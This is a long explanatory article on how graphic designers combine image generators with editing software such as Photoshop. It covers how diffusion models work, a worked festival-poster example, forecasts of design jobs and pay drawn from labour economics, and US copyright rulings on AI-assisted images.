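# Graphic design work when image generators are combined with editing software

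## How designers combine image generators with editing software

Graphic designers arrange words and pictures for practical purposes, such as posters, packages, logos, advertisements and web pages. For some thirty years they have done most of this work in editing software such as Adobe's Photoshop, which lets a person change an image by hand, by layer or by region. In 2022 image generators came into use alongside these programs. These are models that make a picture from a text description, a reference image or both. They can produce in seconds a picture that a designer would once have drawn, photographed or bought from a stock library. Designers can combine the two tools by generating raw pictures and then turning them into a finished piece in the editing software.

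### What clients pay designers for

Making pictures is only part of a graphic designer's job. O*NET OnLine's *Graphic Designers*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists nineteen tasks. Designers talk to clients, research the audience, work out concepts, make or find images, decide the size and position of pictures and text, choose the type, show drafts and make the changes the client wants. They also retouch photographs to remove blemishes, stray objects and odd colours. Once the client approves a design, the designer prepares it for the printer. According to the careers guide Vault, this takes a good understanding of paper, halftones (the patterns of dots that reproduce a photograph in ink) and colour separation (splitting an image into one plate per ink).

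O*NET OnLine also scores the tasks for importance. Entering material into the computer to create layouts scores 93, reviewing final layouts scores 91, and choosing type and arranging pictures and copy scores 90. Using software to generate new images, the task closest to what an image generator does, is sixth on the list. The scores do not measure hours or fees, so they cannot be used to estimate how much of a designer's income depends on making pictures.

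### How noise becomes a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. The UniWorld Team's *UniWorld-Design* (2026) sets out a version common in recent systems. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and decompress images, first turns each training picture into a smaller grid of numbers. Call that grid z₀, and call a grid of pure noise of the same size z₁. Training blends the two in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

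z(t) = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·z₁

At t = 0.3 the blend is 70 percent picture and 30 percent noise. The network receives the blend, t and the picture's caption, and estimates z₁ − z₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. The training program compares the estimate with the true answer, adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error, and goes on to the next picture.

To make a new image, the program runs this process backwards. It has no z₀, so it starts at t = 1 with a new grid of random noise, and the user's prompt takes the place of a caption. The network estimates the direction, and the program takes a small step the opposite way. They repeat this until t reaches 0, and the autoencoder then turns the grid into pixels. The models in *UniWorld-Design* take eight such steps. The prompt affects every step because training has tied captions to kinds of pictures. The same prompt gives a different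 picture each time because the starting noise is random, so a designer can collect many candidates from one sentence.

An image generator produces a flat picture, a single grid of coloured pixels. Designers normally work with layered files, which keep text, pictures and effects separate so that each can be changed later. In *PSDesigner*, Shuai, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 10,000 professional Photoshop files, which averaged about 48 layers each. A flat picture of a bird in front of a lake has no marked boundary around the bird and no water behind it, so a designer who wants to move the bird has to cut it out and fill in the missing water.

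### How a generator changes an existing picture

Inpainting regenerates a selected region of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. The user loads a base image, brushes over the area to change (the mask), and describes in words what should go there (Kapsalis, 2026, *Gen-AI-tecture*). The model then follows the process described above, but its network also receives the unmasked part of the picture, so the new region can match its surroundings in light and perspective.

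A reference image can supplement the prompt or replace it. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes a method that compresses the reference image into a small encoding, so that the generator receives enough information to identify the object but too little to copy it pixel by pixel. This suits an object such as a violin that has to look natural in a new scene, but not a sponsor's logo, which must match the original exactly.

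In instruction-based editing, the user supplies an image and a sentence such as "make it evening", and the model produces a new version of the whole picture. The user does not need to draw a mask, but parts that nobody wanted to change may change too. *Qwen-Image-Layered* (2025) compares a layer-splitting model with an instruction-based editor from the same Qwen family on a handful of examples. The editor had trouble moving and resizing things, and it shifted pixels elsewhere in the image. Subramaniam (2026), in *New Photoshop innovations bring you more choice and control*, writes that Photoshop users can now combine a written instruction with a mask, and everything outside the mask stays untouched. A related tool, Markup, lets the user draw arrows and rough shapes on the image to clarify anything the written instruction leaves vague.

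### A festival poster from brief to delivery

Suppose the organiser of a small folk festival wants a printed poster and a version for phones. A designer might first fill the gaps in this vague brief, then try out elements one by one, and then recombine the good ones. Six designers at the Japanese company CyberAgent, with 10 to 28 years of experience, described this process in *Brief2Design* (Kikuchi and Ogawa, 2026).

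1. Brief (client and designer). The organiser sends a name, a date, a venue and three sponsors' logos, and asks for something warm. The designer finds out who comes to the festival and what the organiser disliked about last year's poster. One of the six designers has ChatGPT suggest keywords at this stage, but finds that its visual ideas often don't work well. This designer settles on a heron playing a fiddle at dusk.

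2. Candidates (designer and generator). The designer writes a prompt, looks at the results and rewrites it. Writing and revising instructions in this way, and choosing among the results, is prompt direction. The generator draws thirty herons.

3. Selection (designer). A picture that looks good alone may leave no room for a title, so the designer tries the best few in a rough layout. One of Kikuchi and Ogawa's interviewees works like this, downloading the promising images, placing them, and generating new ones if they don't quite fit.

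4. Repair (designer and generator). The chosen heron holds two bows. The designer masks the extra one and has the generator fill in the sky behind it. For errors that are hard to put into words, *ExpressEdit* (2026) demonstrates another way inside Photoshop: the user sketches the right shape or colour roughly over the mistake, and a model redraws it properly.

5. Compositing (designer, in editing software). Compositing means combining parts from several images into one picture that looks whole. The heron comes from one candidate, the lake from another, and the stage lights from a photograph of last year's festival. The designer matches the shadows and softens the edges by hand, then uses the generator once more to extend the sky upwards, where the title will go.

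6. Type (designer, in editing software). The designer sets the title, the date and the line-up as live text and places the sponsors' logos from their original files. Recent generators can produce legible lettering, but lettering inside a generated picture is only pixels. If the headline act cancels, correcting live text takes a minute.

7. Colour and size (designer, with software). Screens mix red, green and blue light, while most presses use cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink, which cannot match the brightest screen colours. The designer adjusts the sunset so that it survives printing. A poster of 42 by 59 centimetres at the customary 300 dots per inch also needs roughly 5,000 by 7,000 pixels, so a smaller picture has to go through an upscaling model.

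8. Revision and delivery (client, designer and software). The organiser wants a smaller heron. Because the bird has its own layer, the designer shrinks it without touching the lake. The software then exports a file for the printer, a small image for phones and the layered file, which the festival can use again next year.

The generator does most of the drawing here, but it never acts alone. How designers spend their time depends heavily on steps 4 to 6. For *reComposer*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight professionals who make images for their work, five of them designers or art directors. One said that generators "get to 90% really quickly" and that the last tenth is the hard part. None of the eight used a generator for finished images. Four used one mainly for brainstorming and did the rest by hand. Eight people from one organisation are too few to represent the trade, but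 their reasons for not using generators for finished images are ordinary: they have to use a client's approved fonts and colours, keep a character looking the same in every picture, and make icons match.

### The tools since 2022

Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 made image generators publicly available in 2022. Designers typed a prompt in one program and moved the picture to another. In 2023 Adobe added Generative Fill to Photoshop, which lets the user select a region and type a few words to generate new content on a separate layer. Instruction-based editing spread in 2025 with models such as FLUX.1 Kontext, which Kapsalis used to build a teaching tool. Researchers also connected generators more closely to designers' usual controls. *LACE* (2025), for instance, connects a generator to Photoshop's layers, blending modes and colour curves, so that an artist can adjust a generated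 picture by hand and feed it back for another round.

Assistants that operate the editing program itself arrived in 2026. In June, Adobe (2026) released public test versions in Photoshop, Illustrator (its program for drawings and logos) and InDesign (its program for page layout). A user describes an outcome and the assistant carries out the steps. In Photoshop, it can swap a background, resize a design for every platform or organize the layers. In Illustrator, it can produce fifty versions of a file from a spreadsheet, or check for missing fonts and wrong colour settings before printing.

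The newest products date from November. Adobe (2026) now calls the assistant the Adobe Creative Agent, and has added Firefly Design, a test version of a single workspace for images, drawings, animation, 3D and print. The company also previewed a connection that lets other companies' AI agents work directly in a user's Photoshop and Illustrator files and keeps the layers editable. The current version of Photoshop is Photoshop 2027, according to Creative Bloq's *Adobe unveils Photoshop 2027 with a host of new AI features*. All this information comes from Adobe, and a list of features doesn't show how well they work. Several of the listed tasks, such as changing the background, tidying the layers, resizing and checking the print file, belong to the half of the poster job that the generators of 2022 left to the designer.

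### The shift claim and the replacement claim

One forecast based on these tools, the shift claim, is that designers' work will move to editing, compositing and prompt direction, and that designers will stay in demand. In *Dream Machine*, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) make a broad version of this claim about creative work in general. They see AI as an amplifier of human creativity, and argue that as drawing, lighting and editing become a utility anyone can use, only taste and intent will keep their commercial value. This goes further than the usual shift claim because it includes editing among the skills that lose commercial value.

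Designers interviewed for *What's Next?* (2024) described AI as an assistant that needs human judgement. One used as little AI as possible for clients who highly valued art and design. Clients who care less about design are presumably the most likely to try doing without a designer.

The replacement claim is that generators reduce the number of designers clients pay. It holds if a festival organiser can make an acceptable poster alone, or if one designer can serve the clients who used to keep three busy, even if the generator can't match a good designer. Some developers openly aim to let people make designs themselves. Shuai and colleagues built their system, which assembles a layered Photoshop file from a written request, so that non-specialists could produce professional work. Adobe says the assistant in Firefly, its separate AI studio, offers people who run a business alone a complete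 logo and colour palette from a short description.

The two forecasts overlap more than they seem to, because the content of work and the amount of it can change separately. Suppose a poster used to take twenty hours, including twelve spent drawing the picture, and now takes ten, including two spent directing the generator and repairing its output. The content of the job has changed just as the shift claim predicts. If clients still order a hundred posters a year, paid work falls from 2,000 hours to 1,000, but it stays at 2,000 if lower prices bring in another hundred orders. A designer's working day looks the same in both cases, so watching designers at work can settle the first half of the shift claim, about content, but settling the second half, about amount, requires counting commissions, hours, jobs and pay.

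## Arguments that design work will shift rather than disappear, and the replies

Online commentators were already arguing about the future of paid picture-making in August 2022, the month Stable Diffusion came out. A competitive player of trading-card games, who had also helped to test some, worked out what it would cost to illustrate a new set. Artists charged roughly $200 to $1,000 a card, so a hundred cards cost at least $20,000. A Midjourney subscription with private images cost $50 a month, four hundred times less if one month was enough. Another commentator objected that this left out the labour. Someone with a good eye still had to write the prompts and throw away the failures, which took about half an hour a card, while an artist took 5 to 20 hours. On that reckoning the saving was ten- to twentyfold. (Hiring an artist takes supervision too, with sketches to review and days of waiting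 between rounds, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.)

Even the smaller saving is bad for illustrators. At half an hour a card, a hundred cards take fifty hours, whereas drawing them took 500 to 2,000. Those fifty hours consist of prompt direction, which fits the claim that design work will shift. But the set now provides a little over a week of paid work instead of three months to a year, and the games company would have to publish at least ten times as many cards to keep the same number of people busy.

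Some commentators wouldn't call image generators a shake-up until commission prices fell, artists lost jobs or a major project moved its art budget. They also gave technical reasons to keep paying artists, since the generators of the time garbled lettering, often distorted faces and had trouble keeping one style across a set of images.

### Describing a picture in words

These complaints belong to a more general argument that words can't specify a picture precisely, so someone has to adjust it by hand. A designer with fifteen years' experience of making creative tools makes this case in Adobe's *You can't describe your way to great design*. A creative director working on a campaign image might lay a paper texture over a portrait to see if it adds grit, then cool all the colours, then copy a layer and remove its colour to see how the contrast changes. The director doesn't plan these moves,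 and finds out what the picture needs by making them. On a canvas, each try takes less than a second. With a prompt, the director has to put the idea into words, wait, judge the result and reword the prompt, and by then the impulse has gone. The Adobe designer thinks instruction-based editing has the same fault, because the user still has to put decisions about space and tone into words.

Agencies supply some evidence for this. According to the Adobe designer, agency staff build chains of tools in ComfyUI, a program in which the user wires together separate steps such as cutting out a figure, relighting it and compositing. Technologists then make the chains repeatable. This is skilled work, mostly editing and directing generators. Dorsen (2022), an artist who also writes code, made the related complaint that with early generators it was almost impossible to know what difference one word in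 a prompt made, so prompting felt like playing a slot machine.

This argument mixes two obstacles. Sometimes the model doesn't produce what the user asked for, or the user doesn't know what to ask for until they see an image.

Better models have made wrong results much less of a problem. In Marketing Brew's 2022 article *How much should graphic designers worry about DALL-E 2?*, Jolyon White, creative director of the London agency 10 Days, describes entering exactly the same data a second time and getting nothing close to the first picture. In *Prompting the E-Brushes*, Mei (2024) asked ChatGPT for a picture of an American man and then for a more American one. The model changed the composition as well as the man's build, age and race. Designers can now use a mask in Photoshop to confine such changes to one region, and recent generators can produce correctly spelled text.

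Inconsistent style, the main worry about the card sets, has also become less of a problem. Jones (2023) reported in *Generative AI won't kill graphic design jobs* that by October 2023 a company could give Adobe's Firefly a few of its marketing materials and get new pictures in its own visual style. But a set of cards needs more than a common style. The brief for one card may name only the character's faction, and the artist has to know that this means a black and red palette and perhaps the faction's emblem. Lettering and general style are mostly no longer reasons to hire someone, but for the professionals whom Li and colleagues interviewed, matching a character or brand exactly still is one.

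A better model alone does less for users who don't yet know what they want. Generating many variants helps a little, since looking through thirty versions of a heron can also show them what a poster needs. Better controls help more. One commentator in 2022 expected artists to draw stick figures in different colours and have a model turn each into a finished character. Photoshop's Markup tool and the sketching method in *ExpressEdit* now come close to that. The Adobe designer would go further, with a canvas where software responds to gestures, makes the masks and prepares the next few steps.

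Such a canvas would also make each designer faster, and the Adobe designer predicts that companies that now need ten creatives will soon need two or three. Those who remain will set the intent and make decisions about taste, which the designer considers a more demanding role. For all ten to keep their jobs, companies would have to commission three to five times as much work. The designer, who advocates adjusting pictures by hand, therefore agrees that the content of design work will shift but expects there to be less work for designers.

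### Judgement and routine work

Adjusting by hand matters most for ambitious pictures. For a webinar card or a slide, the Adobe designer thinks an automatic layout within the brand's rules works well. Supporters of the shift claim also argue that clients pay for judgement, knowledge of the brand and someone to take responsibility, which could apply to plainer jobs too. Ashley Still, then Adobe's senior vice president of digital media, told Jones that companies would still need designers to guide the AI, and that designers would always get better results from a generator than other people because they know how to construct an idea, even in a text prompt. White made a similar point to Marketing Brew, saying that design has no strict formula and that being creative would be easy if it had one.

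Clients pay designers partly for knowing their preferences and being reachable when something goes wrong. A designer who has made a folk festival's posters for five years knows that the organiser hates orange and that one sponsor insists on having its logo on the left. If the printer delivers two thousand posters with the wrong date, the organiser also wants someone to ring.

But Still was selling software to designers and had a reason to reassure them. Still also hoped that more employees throughout client companies would use Adobe's tools. A salesperson who can make a flyer in Firefly no longer has to ask the design department for one. Clients also already know their own brand, often better than an outside designer does. The Adobe designer expects brand managers to generate their own material and marketers to skip the agency.

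C.J. Yeh, a professor of communication design at the Fashion Institute of Technology in New York, was blunter, telling Marketing Brew that most of what human designers produce is "mundane work that doesn't need to be masterpieces anyway." Yeh expected AI to reduce the number of designers without replacing all of them. Yeh's example was Luban, a tool that the Chinese retail company Alibaba used to make more than six million banner advertisements for 200,000 merchants during its Double 11 shopping festival in 2018. Yeh thought none of the banners was a masterpiece, but that they were effective as banners.

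Luban shows that automatic design can be good enough to use, but it's poor evidence about jobs. The figures come to about thirty banners per merchant, and many of the smaller merchants would surely never have hired a designer to make that many for one festival, so much of the output didn't replace designers' work. Yeh's observation about mundane work is the more worrying part of the reply, because it concerns commissions that designers already have. If most of those commissions only need to be adequate, superior judgement is worth paying for in only a minority of cases.

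In the Los Angeles Times' *Beware a world where artists are replaced by robots. It’s starting now* (2022), the artist Molly Crabapple predicted that a tiny elite of artists would survive, because its work would serve as a status symbol, and that everyone else would be gone. The only work left for the rest would be the "dull, low-paid and replaceable" task of tidying up AI-generated noses. Generated pictures had flaws, such as extra fingers, but publishers had already used them for book covers and editorial illustrations, the ordinary commissions that many illustrators live on. In Document Journal (2023), Crabapple explained that illustrators are so exposed because they make many drawings, often for very little money each, while a gallery artist may sell one piece to a rich collector.

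Crabapple's forecast partly agrees with the claim that design work will shift. Both expect people to spend their time correcting generated pictures, but Crabapple expects this work to be miserable and badly paid. Since 2022 the models have become better at noses and fingers, so those need less correction than Crabapple foresaw. The forecast fits illustrators better than graphic designers, because an illustrator sells the picture itself, while a designer also sells the layout, the type and a file that prints properly.

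Judging takes less time than drawing, which is a problem for designers even where clients pay for judgement. An art director can choose among thirty images of a heron in ten minutes. If the choice is the valuable part of the job, one person with good taste can serve many more clients than before, and other designers have to find clients elsewhere.

### Cameras, typesetters and translators

People who argue that design work will shift often cite history. Still told Jones that people thought the camera would end painting, but painting survived and a new type of content emerged. Digital cameras later let many more people take photographs without removing the need for professional photographers. According to Dazed, the French painter Paul Delaroche was wrong to be pessimistic about painting, because photography helped bring about new kinds of painting such as Cubism.

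These examples mostly concern whether an art survives, but a trade within it can still disappear. Painters of miniature portraits lost most of their customers to photographers in the nineteenth century. The Adobe essay uses digital cameras to support the opposite conclusion to Still's. It argues that once cheap cameras and smartphones were good enough, clients no longer needed a professional for routine portraits and product shots, and the middle tier of commercial photography collapsed while the top photographers kept their position. Neither Still nor the essay gives any figures. The two accounts are compatible, because professional photography as a whole can survive the loss of its middle tier.

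Desktop publishing is a closer comparison, since it changed graphic design itself. Until the mid-1980s, a designer marked up a typed manuscript with type sizes and line widths and sent it to a typesetting firm. The firm sent back strips of type, and someone pasted them onto boards for the printer's camera. PageMaker, which Aldus released for the Apple Macintosh in 1985, let one person do all this on a screen. Typesetting largely disappeared as a separate trade because designers took over the task, which the designer of the festival poster still does.

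That history should reassure designers only if their position now resembles that of designers in 1985 rather than that of typesetters. Designers took over typesetting because they had the new program, PageMaker. In Still's favour, office workers had it too and began making their own newsletters, many of them ugly, yet the design profession grew. But PageMaker supplied no ideas or pictures, and office workers with no sense of layout produced bad layouts. An image generator gives the same workers something that already looks finished. Whether clients are satisfied with it matters more than what happened in 1985.

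Translators have already been through the kind of shift predicted for designers. Many agencies now run a text through machine translation first and pay a translator to correct the result, which the trade calls post-editing. The work has shifted from writing to editing, and the people who do it are still translators. But agencies usually pay less per word for post-editing than for translation from scratch, reasoning that it takes less time. If an agency pays 60 percent of the full rate, a translator has to edit two-thirds more words an hour to earn the same, and has to receive two-thirds more words to edit. A good machine draft may make that speed possible, but a bad one may take as long to fix as a new translation would, and the translator still earns the lower rate.

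Designers could easily end up in the same trap. A client who brings a picture that looks 90 percent finished will probably expect to pay a tenth of the usual price, even though most of the difficult work remains. Whether the designer has to accept that depends on whether the client can find someone else, or another model, to finish the picture for less.

### Copyright in AI-assisted images

Copyright may give clients a reason, unrelated to quality, to pay for human work. A copyright owner can stop others from copying and selling a picture. In the United States only a human can be an author, so nobody holds the copyright in a picture that a machine made alone. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this rule by naming an AI system as the sole author of an image. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026,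 according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026).

Thaler claimed no human contribution, so the courts didn't have to decide how much copyright requires. The U.S. Copyright Office took up that question in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It concluded that a prompt, however detailed, doesn't make its writer the author of the picture, at least with the tools then available. A prompt conveys an idea, and copyright covers only the particular way a person expresses an idea.

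The U.S. Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat with spectacles, in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. Gemini determined the breed, pose and expression, left out the highly detailed wood that the prompt requested, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat on a second run. In the Office's view, rewriting a prompt hundreds of times isn't authorship, because each attempt is like rolling the dice again, and picking the best result isn't authorship either. The effort involved doesn't count, because US copyright protects original expression rather than hard work. Some people had compared prompting to Jackson Pollock's painting, because he couldn't control exactly where his splashes of paint landed. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the place of each addition, and physically carried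 out those choices himself.

People can still own part of an AI-assisted picture if they put their own drawing or photograph into it, arrange generated parts creatively, or change the generated picture enough to add something original. Four decisions show how the Office has applied these rules.

| Work | What the person did | What the Office decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book | Selected generated pictures and arranged them with text | Copyright covers the selection and arrangement, but not the generated pictures themselves (February 2023) |
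| *Rose Enigma* | Drew a face and roses by hand and had a generator render them realistically | Registration covers only the human drawing still visible in the result (March 2023) |
| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | Wrote more than 600 prompts, edited the result in Photoshop and enlarged it | No registration for the picture as a whole (September 2023) |
| *Suryast* | Took a photograph and had software restyle it after Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* | No registration (December 2023) |

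*Rose Enigma* and *Suryast* both began with a person's own picture. The Copyright Office could still make out the artist's outlines, stems and leaves in the generated version of *Rose Enigma*, but it didn't find the photograph clearly visible in *Suryast*. Ankit Sahni, who owns the photograph, disagrees and sued in May 2026. The Office accepts that Midjourney's inpainting tool, which regenerates a chosen region of an image, gives users control over where individual elements go that a prompt alone doesn't. It decides case by case whether the resulting changes are original enough for copyright.

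*Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, is the most important case for designers because its maker, Jason Allen, combined a generator with editing software. The U.S. Copyright Office agreed that Allen had added creative work of his own, and was willing to register the picture if he disclaimed the part that Midjourney had made. Allen refused and sued. In the Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's lawyers wrote that Allen could probably have registered the picture by accepting this condition. They also reported thousands of registrations for works created using AI. In early 2025 the Office had counted hundreds of works containing AI-generated material.

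Allen replies that the Office holds AI users to a stricter standard than photographers, who own their pictures even when chance plays a part. Mei similarly argues that prompt writers control the picture much as a traditional artist does, because they adjust, refine and select at every stage. Mei's own experiment with the American man counts against this view, because one small change to the prompt altered nearly everything in the picture. Mei concludes that keeping an image consistent takes hands-on editing, which supports Allen's claim to the Photoshop work more than the claim to the 600 prompts.

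The Colorado court had not ruled by early July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). A broad victory for Allen would let people own pictures they made by prompting alone, giving clients less reason to pay for editing. A narrower one might only oblige the Office to look more closely at the facts of each application. Better generators could have the same effect as a broad victory. The Office's case against prompts, like the Adobe designer's essay, rests on the observation that words leave most of a picture undecided, and the Office has said that better control could change its conclusion. If generators come to follow instructions exactly, both reasons for editing by hand, control and copyright, will weaken. More automation could also have the opposite effect, because a program that silently rewrites a user's prompt reduces the user's control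 and so weakens their claim to authorship.

Other countries have different standards for copyright in generated images. The U.S. Copyright Office recounts that the Beijing Internet Court decided in 2023 that a person who had used more than 150 prompts in Stable Diffusion, and then adjusted the result, was the author of the image. Japan's guidelines consider how detailed the instructions were, how many attempts were made, how the person selected among the results, and any later corrections by hand. South Korea's position is closer to the American one, and protects only the parts that a person has changed. British law has long protected computer-generated works without a human author, though it was unclear in early 2025 whether this applied to image generators. A client in China may therefore get copyright through repeated prompting in cases where an American client would have to pay someone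 to edit the image.

Under American rules, the designer of the festival poster gets no copyright for writing the prompts or for choosing the best of thirty herons. The designer probably does get a copyright in the arrangement of the heron, lake, stage lights and type, although the Copyright Office generally won't register a combination of only two or three elements. A rival festival couldn't copy the whole poster, but somebody could cut out the generated heron and print it on T-shirts, and removing its extra bow would hardly have changed that. If the designer had first drawn the heron by hand and then had the generator paint it in, as the maker of *Rose Enigma* did with the roses, copyright would have protected the drawing wherever it still showed.

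Copyright gives clients some reason to pay for human work, but only in limited cases. Many commissions are for advertisements and posters that nobody will want to copy a month later. A company can protect a logo as a trademark no matter who drew it, because trademark protection depends on the logo's use in business. Copyright also requires only a human author, who could be the client's own marketing assistant rather than a designer. Clients that want to sell the same picture for years, such as a publisher with a series of book covers or a toy maker with a character, have the most to lose. They would do better to pay an illustrator to create the picture than to pay someone to edit a generated one.

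## What economic theory predicts when part of a design job is automated

Taste and copyright may give some clients a reason to keep hiring designers, but they don't settle how much work there will be. Economists usually approach that question by splitting a job into tasks, since a machine rarely takes over a whole occupation at once. Suppose an advertising campaign used to take a designer 100 hours. With an image generator the pictures take a tenth of the time, but someone has to direct the generator and repair its mistakes. (All the hours are invented.)

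| Task | Hours before | Hours with a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Image-making | 40 | 4 |
| Prompt direction | 0 | 8 |
| Repair | 0 | 6 |
| Editing | 25 | 25 |
| Concept | 20 | 20 |
| Client contact | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

Editing, repair and prompt direction together rise from a quarter of the job to half, or 39 of 78 hours. The shift claim predicts this change in the job's content. Whether designers get more or less paid work depends on what clients do with the saving and who else can do the remaining tasks.

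### Lost tasks and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) sets out the model many economists now start from. Firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Workers lose a task when the machine becomes cheaper, an effect called displacement. In the campaign, displacement removes 36 hours of image-making. But such campaigns now cost less, so clients may order more of them, and each extra order brings 20 hours of concept work and 15 of client contact. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines. Here the new tasks are prompt direction and repair, which take 14 hours and replace about two-fifths of the hours lost.

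In this model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, but nothing guarantees that enough of them will appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of employment in the three decades before 2019 partly to faster displacement and partly to a weaker supply of new tasks. Repair is a new task that exists because generators still make errors, such as drawing a heron with two bows, and a better generator would eliminate it. Prompt direction may last longer, since somebody has to decide what the picture should show.

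*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theory, including the worry about "so-so automation". A machine that is only slightly better than a worker still replaces the worker on a task, but it saves the customer so little that demand hardly grows. Image generators don't fit this description well. A subscription costs very little next to a designer's wages, so the client saves nearly all the wages for the hours that designers lose, which gives demand the best chance of growing. The exception is a generator whose pictures need a lot of repair. In the campaign, 28 hours of repair would use up the whole saving.

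The basic model also compares the economy before and after a change but leaves out the transition. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that it assumes people who lose one task move smoothly to another, perhaps at lower pay. But an illustrator who has painted in watercolour for twenty years may not find anyone willing to pay them for six hours of repair work in Photoshop.

### Whether the generator takes the hard part

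Repairing generated images may also pay less per hour than drawing. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that pay depends on whether automation removes a job's expert tasks or its easy ones. They compare two kinds of clerk whose routine work was computerized. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which needs training. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

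Between 1980 and 2018 the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to who qualifies for each job. A worker has to be able to do every task that isn't automated, so the hardest remaining task sets the entry requirement. Automating the hardest task allows more people to do the job, and their competition lowers pay. If only the easy tasks are automated, qualified workers get more done, and few others can join them.

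Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They scored each task's expertise by the vocabulary of its description, because rare words specific to one field tend to indicate specialist work. In occupations that lost expert tasks, pay fell and employment rose relative to the rest of the economy. The reverse happened in occupations that lost inexpert tasks. Apart from the effect of expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink.

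Drawing is usually the hardest thing an illustrator does. Once a generator can do the drawing, anyone who can write a prompt and paint out mistakes such as an extra bow can compete, so pay should fall even if more people sell pictures. Crabapple's forecast of dull, badly paid work tidying up noses is close to this. An art director who used to spend days searching stock libraries and cutting out figures loses easy work but keeps the concept, the choice of picture and the client, so their pay should rise. Most graphic designers are somewhere between these two cases. O*NET OnLine ranks layout and type above making images in importance, but it doesn't rate how hard the tasks are.

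Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, observe that one technology can raise the barriers to elite occupations while opening others to more people. Generators might do both within the design trade, which would be hard on beginners. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models how firms divide tasks among jobs, and finds that automation can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated work. In an agency, the art director would stay and the junior who did the cutting out would go. (The model leaves open where the next art director would come from.)

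The expertise model makes two assumptions that may not hold for design. It ranks all skills on a single scale, so that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, but many gifted illustrators are bad at dealing with clients. It also assumes that customers buy much more when prices fall. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that without this assumption, the number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because customers already had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

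### Doing the remaining tasks better

A more hopeful argument for designers starts from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory describes production in which the qualities of the parts multiply, so one bad part can ruin the whole product. For example, a poster with a beautiful heron is worthless if the date is wrong.

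In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Suppose a designer has 60 hours for concept, picture and layout, and each hour spent on a task adds one point to its quality. With 20 hours for each, the poster scores 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. If a generator makes the picture, the designer can spend 30 hours each on the concept and the layout. The poster then scores 900 times the quality of the picture, so it scores higher than before even if the generated picture scores only 9 points, less than half the 20 points of the designer's own.

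Once a generator makes the picture, the score that the next program needs to be worth using rises. A layout program has to score more than 15 points, because the designer can now spend 30 hours on the layout. A program that then replaces the designer's work on the concept has to score more than 60. A good generated picture also makes improvements to the other parts of the design more valuable. If the picture scores 20, an extra point on the concept adds 600 to the total, compared with 400 before the generator was used. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, and that forecasts that only add up the exposed tasks in a job overstate the losses.

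This argument probably applies better to a brand launch than to a webinar card, because it assumes that each extra hour improves the result and that the client will pay for the improvement. The designer in the O-ring example still works 60 hours and delivers something better, whereas the designer in the campaign delivers the same thing in 78 hours instead of 100. A client who was already satisfied has good reason to prefer the shorter job. Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that wage effects become harder to predict once a machine might plausibly do the whole job, because the employer then has an alternative to the worker.

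### Why editing may not stay with the designer

The claim that design work will shift to editing holds only if people keep doing the editing. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they will. It models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as a chain. A firm may then give AI a step that people do better, if AI already does the steps before and after it. The patterns of automation examined in the paper fit the model, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

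For the festival poster, the generator draws the heron and later extends the sky. In between, the designer removes the extra bow and combines the pictures. If a model can do those middle steps passably, it may be cheaper to have it do the whole sequence and have the designer check only the result. Concept work and client contact come at the start and end of the job, where they are harder to fold into a chain of automated steps. By this reasoning, editing is one of the less secure kinds of work for designers to move into.

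Some tasks are hard to separate from the rest of a job, even if a machine does them well. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, call a job a weak bundle if its tasks are easy to separate and a strong bundle if they are not. In a strong bundle, AI helps with a task, but the worker still sells the whole service. Garicano's essay for the newsletter Silicon Continent, *The task is not the job*, gives three reasons tasks stay bundled: customers' needs are unpredictable, doing one task makes the worker better at another, and someone has to be accountable for the joint result. An illustration for one trading card is easy to separate from the rest of the product because its brief is fixed. Work on the festival poster is harder to split up, since the organiser keeps changing the brief and wants someone to ring when the date is wrong.

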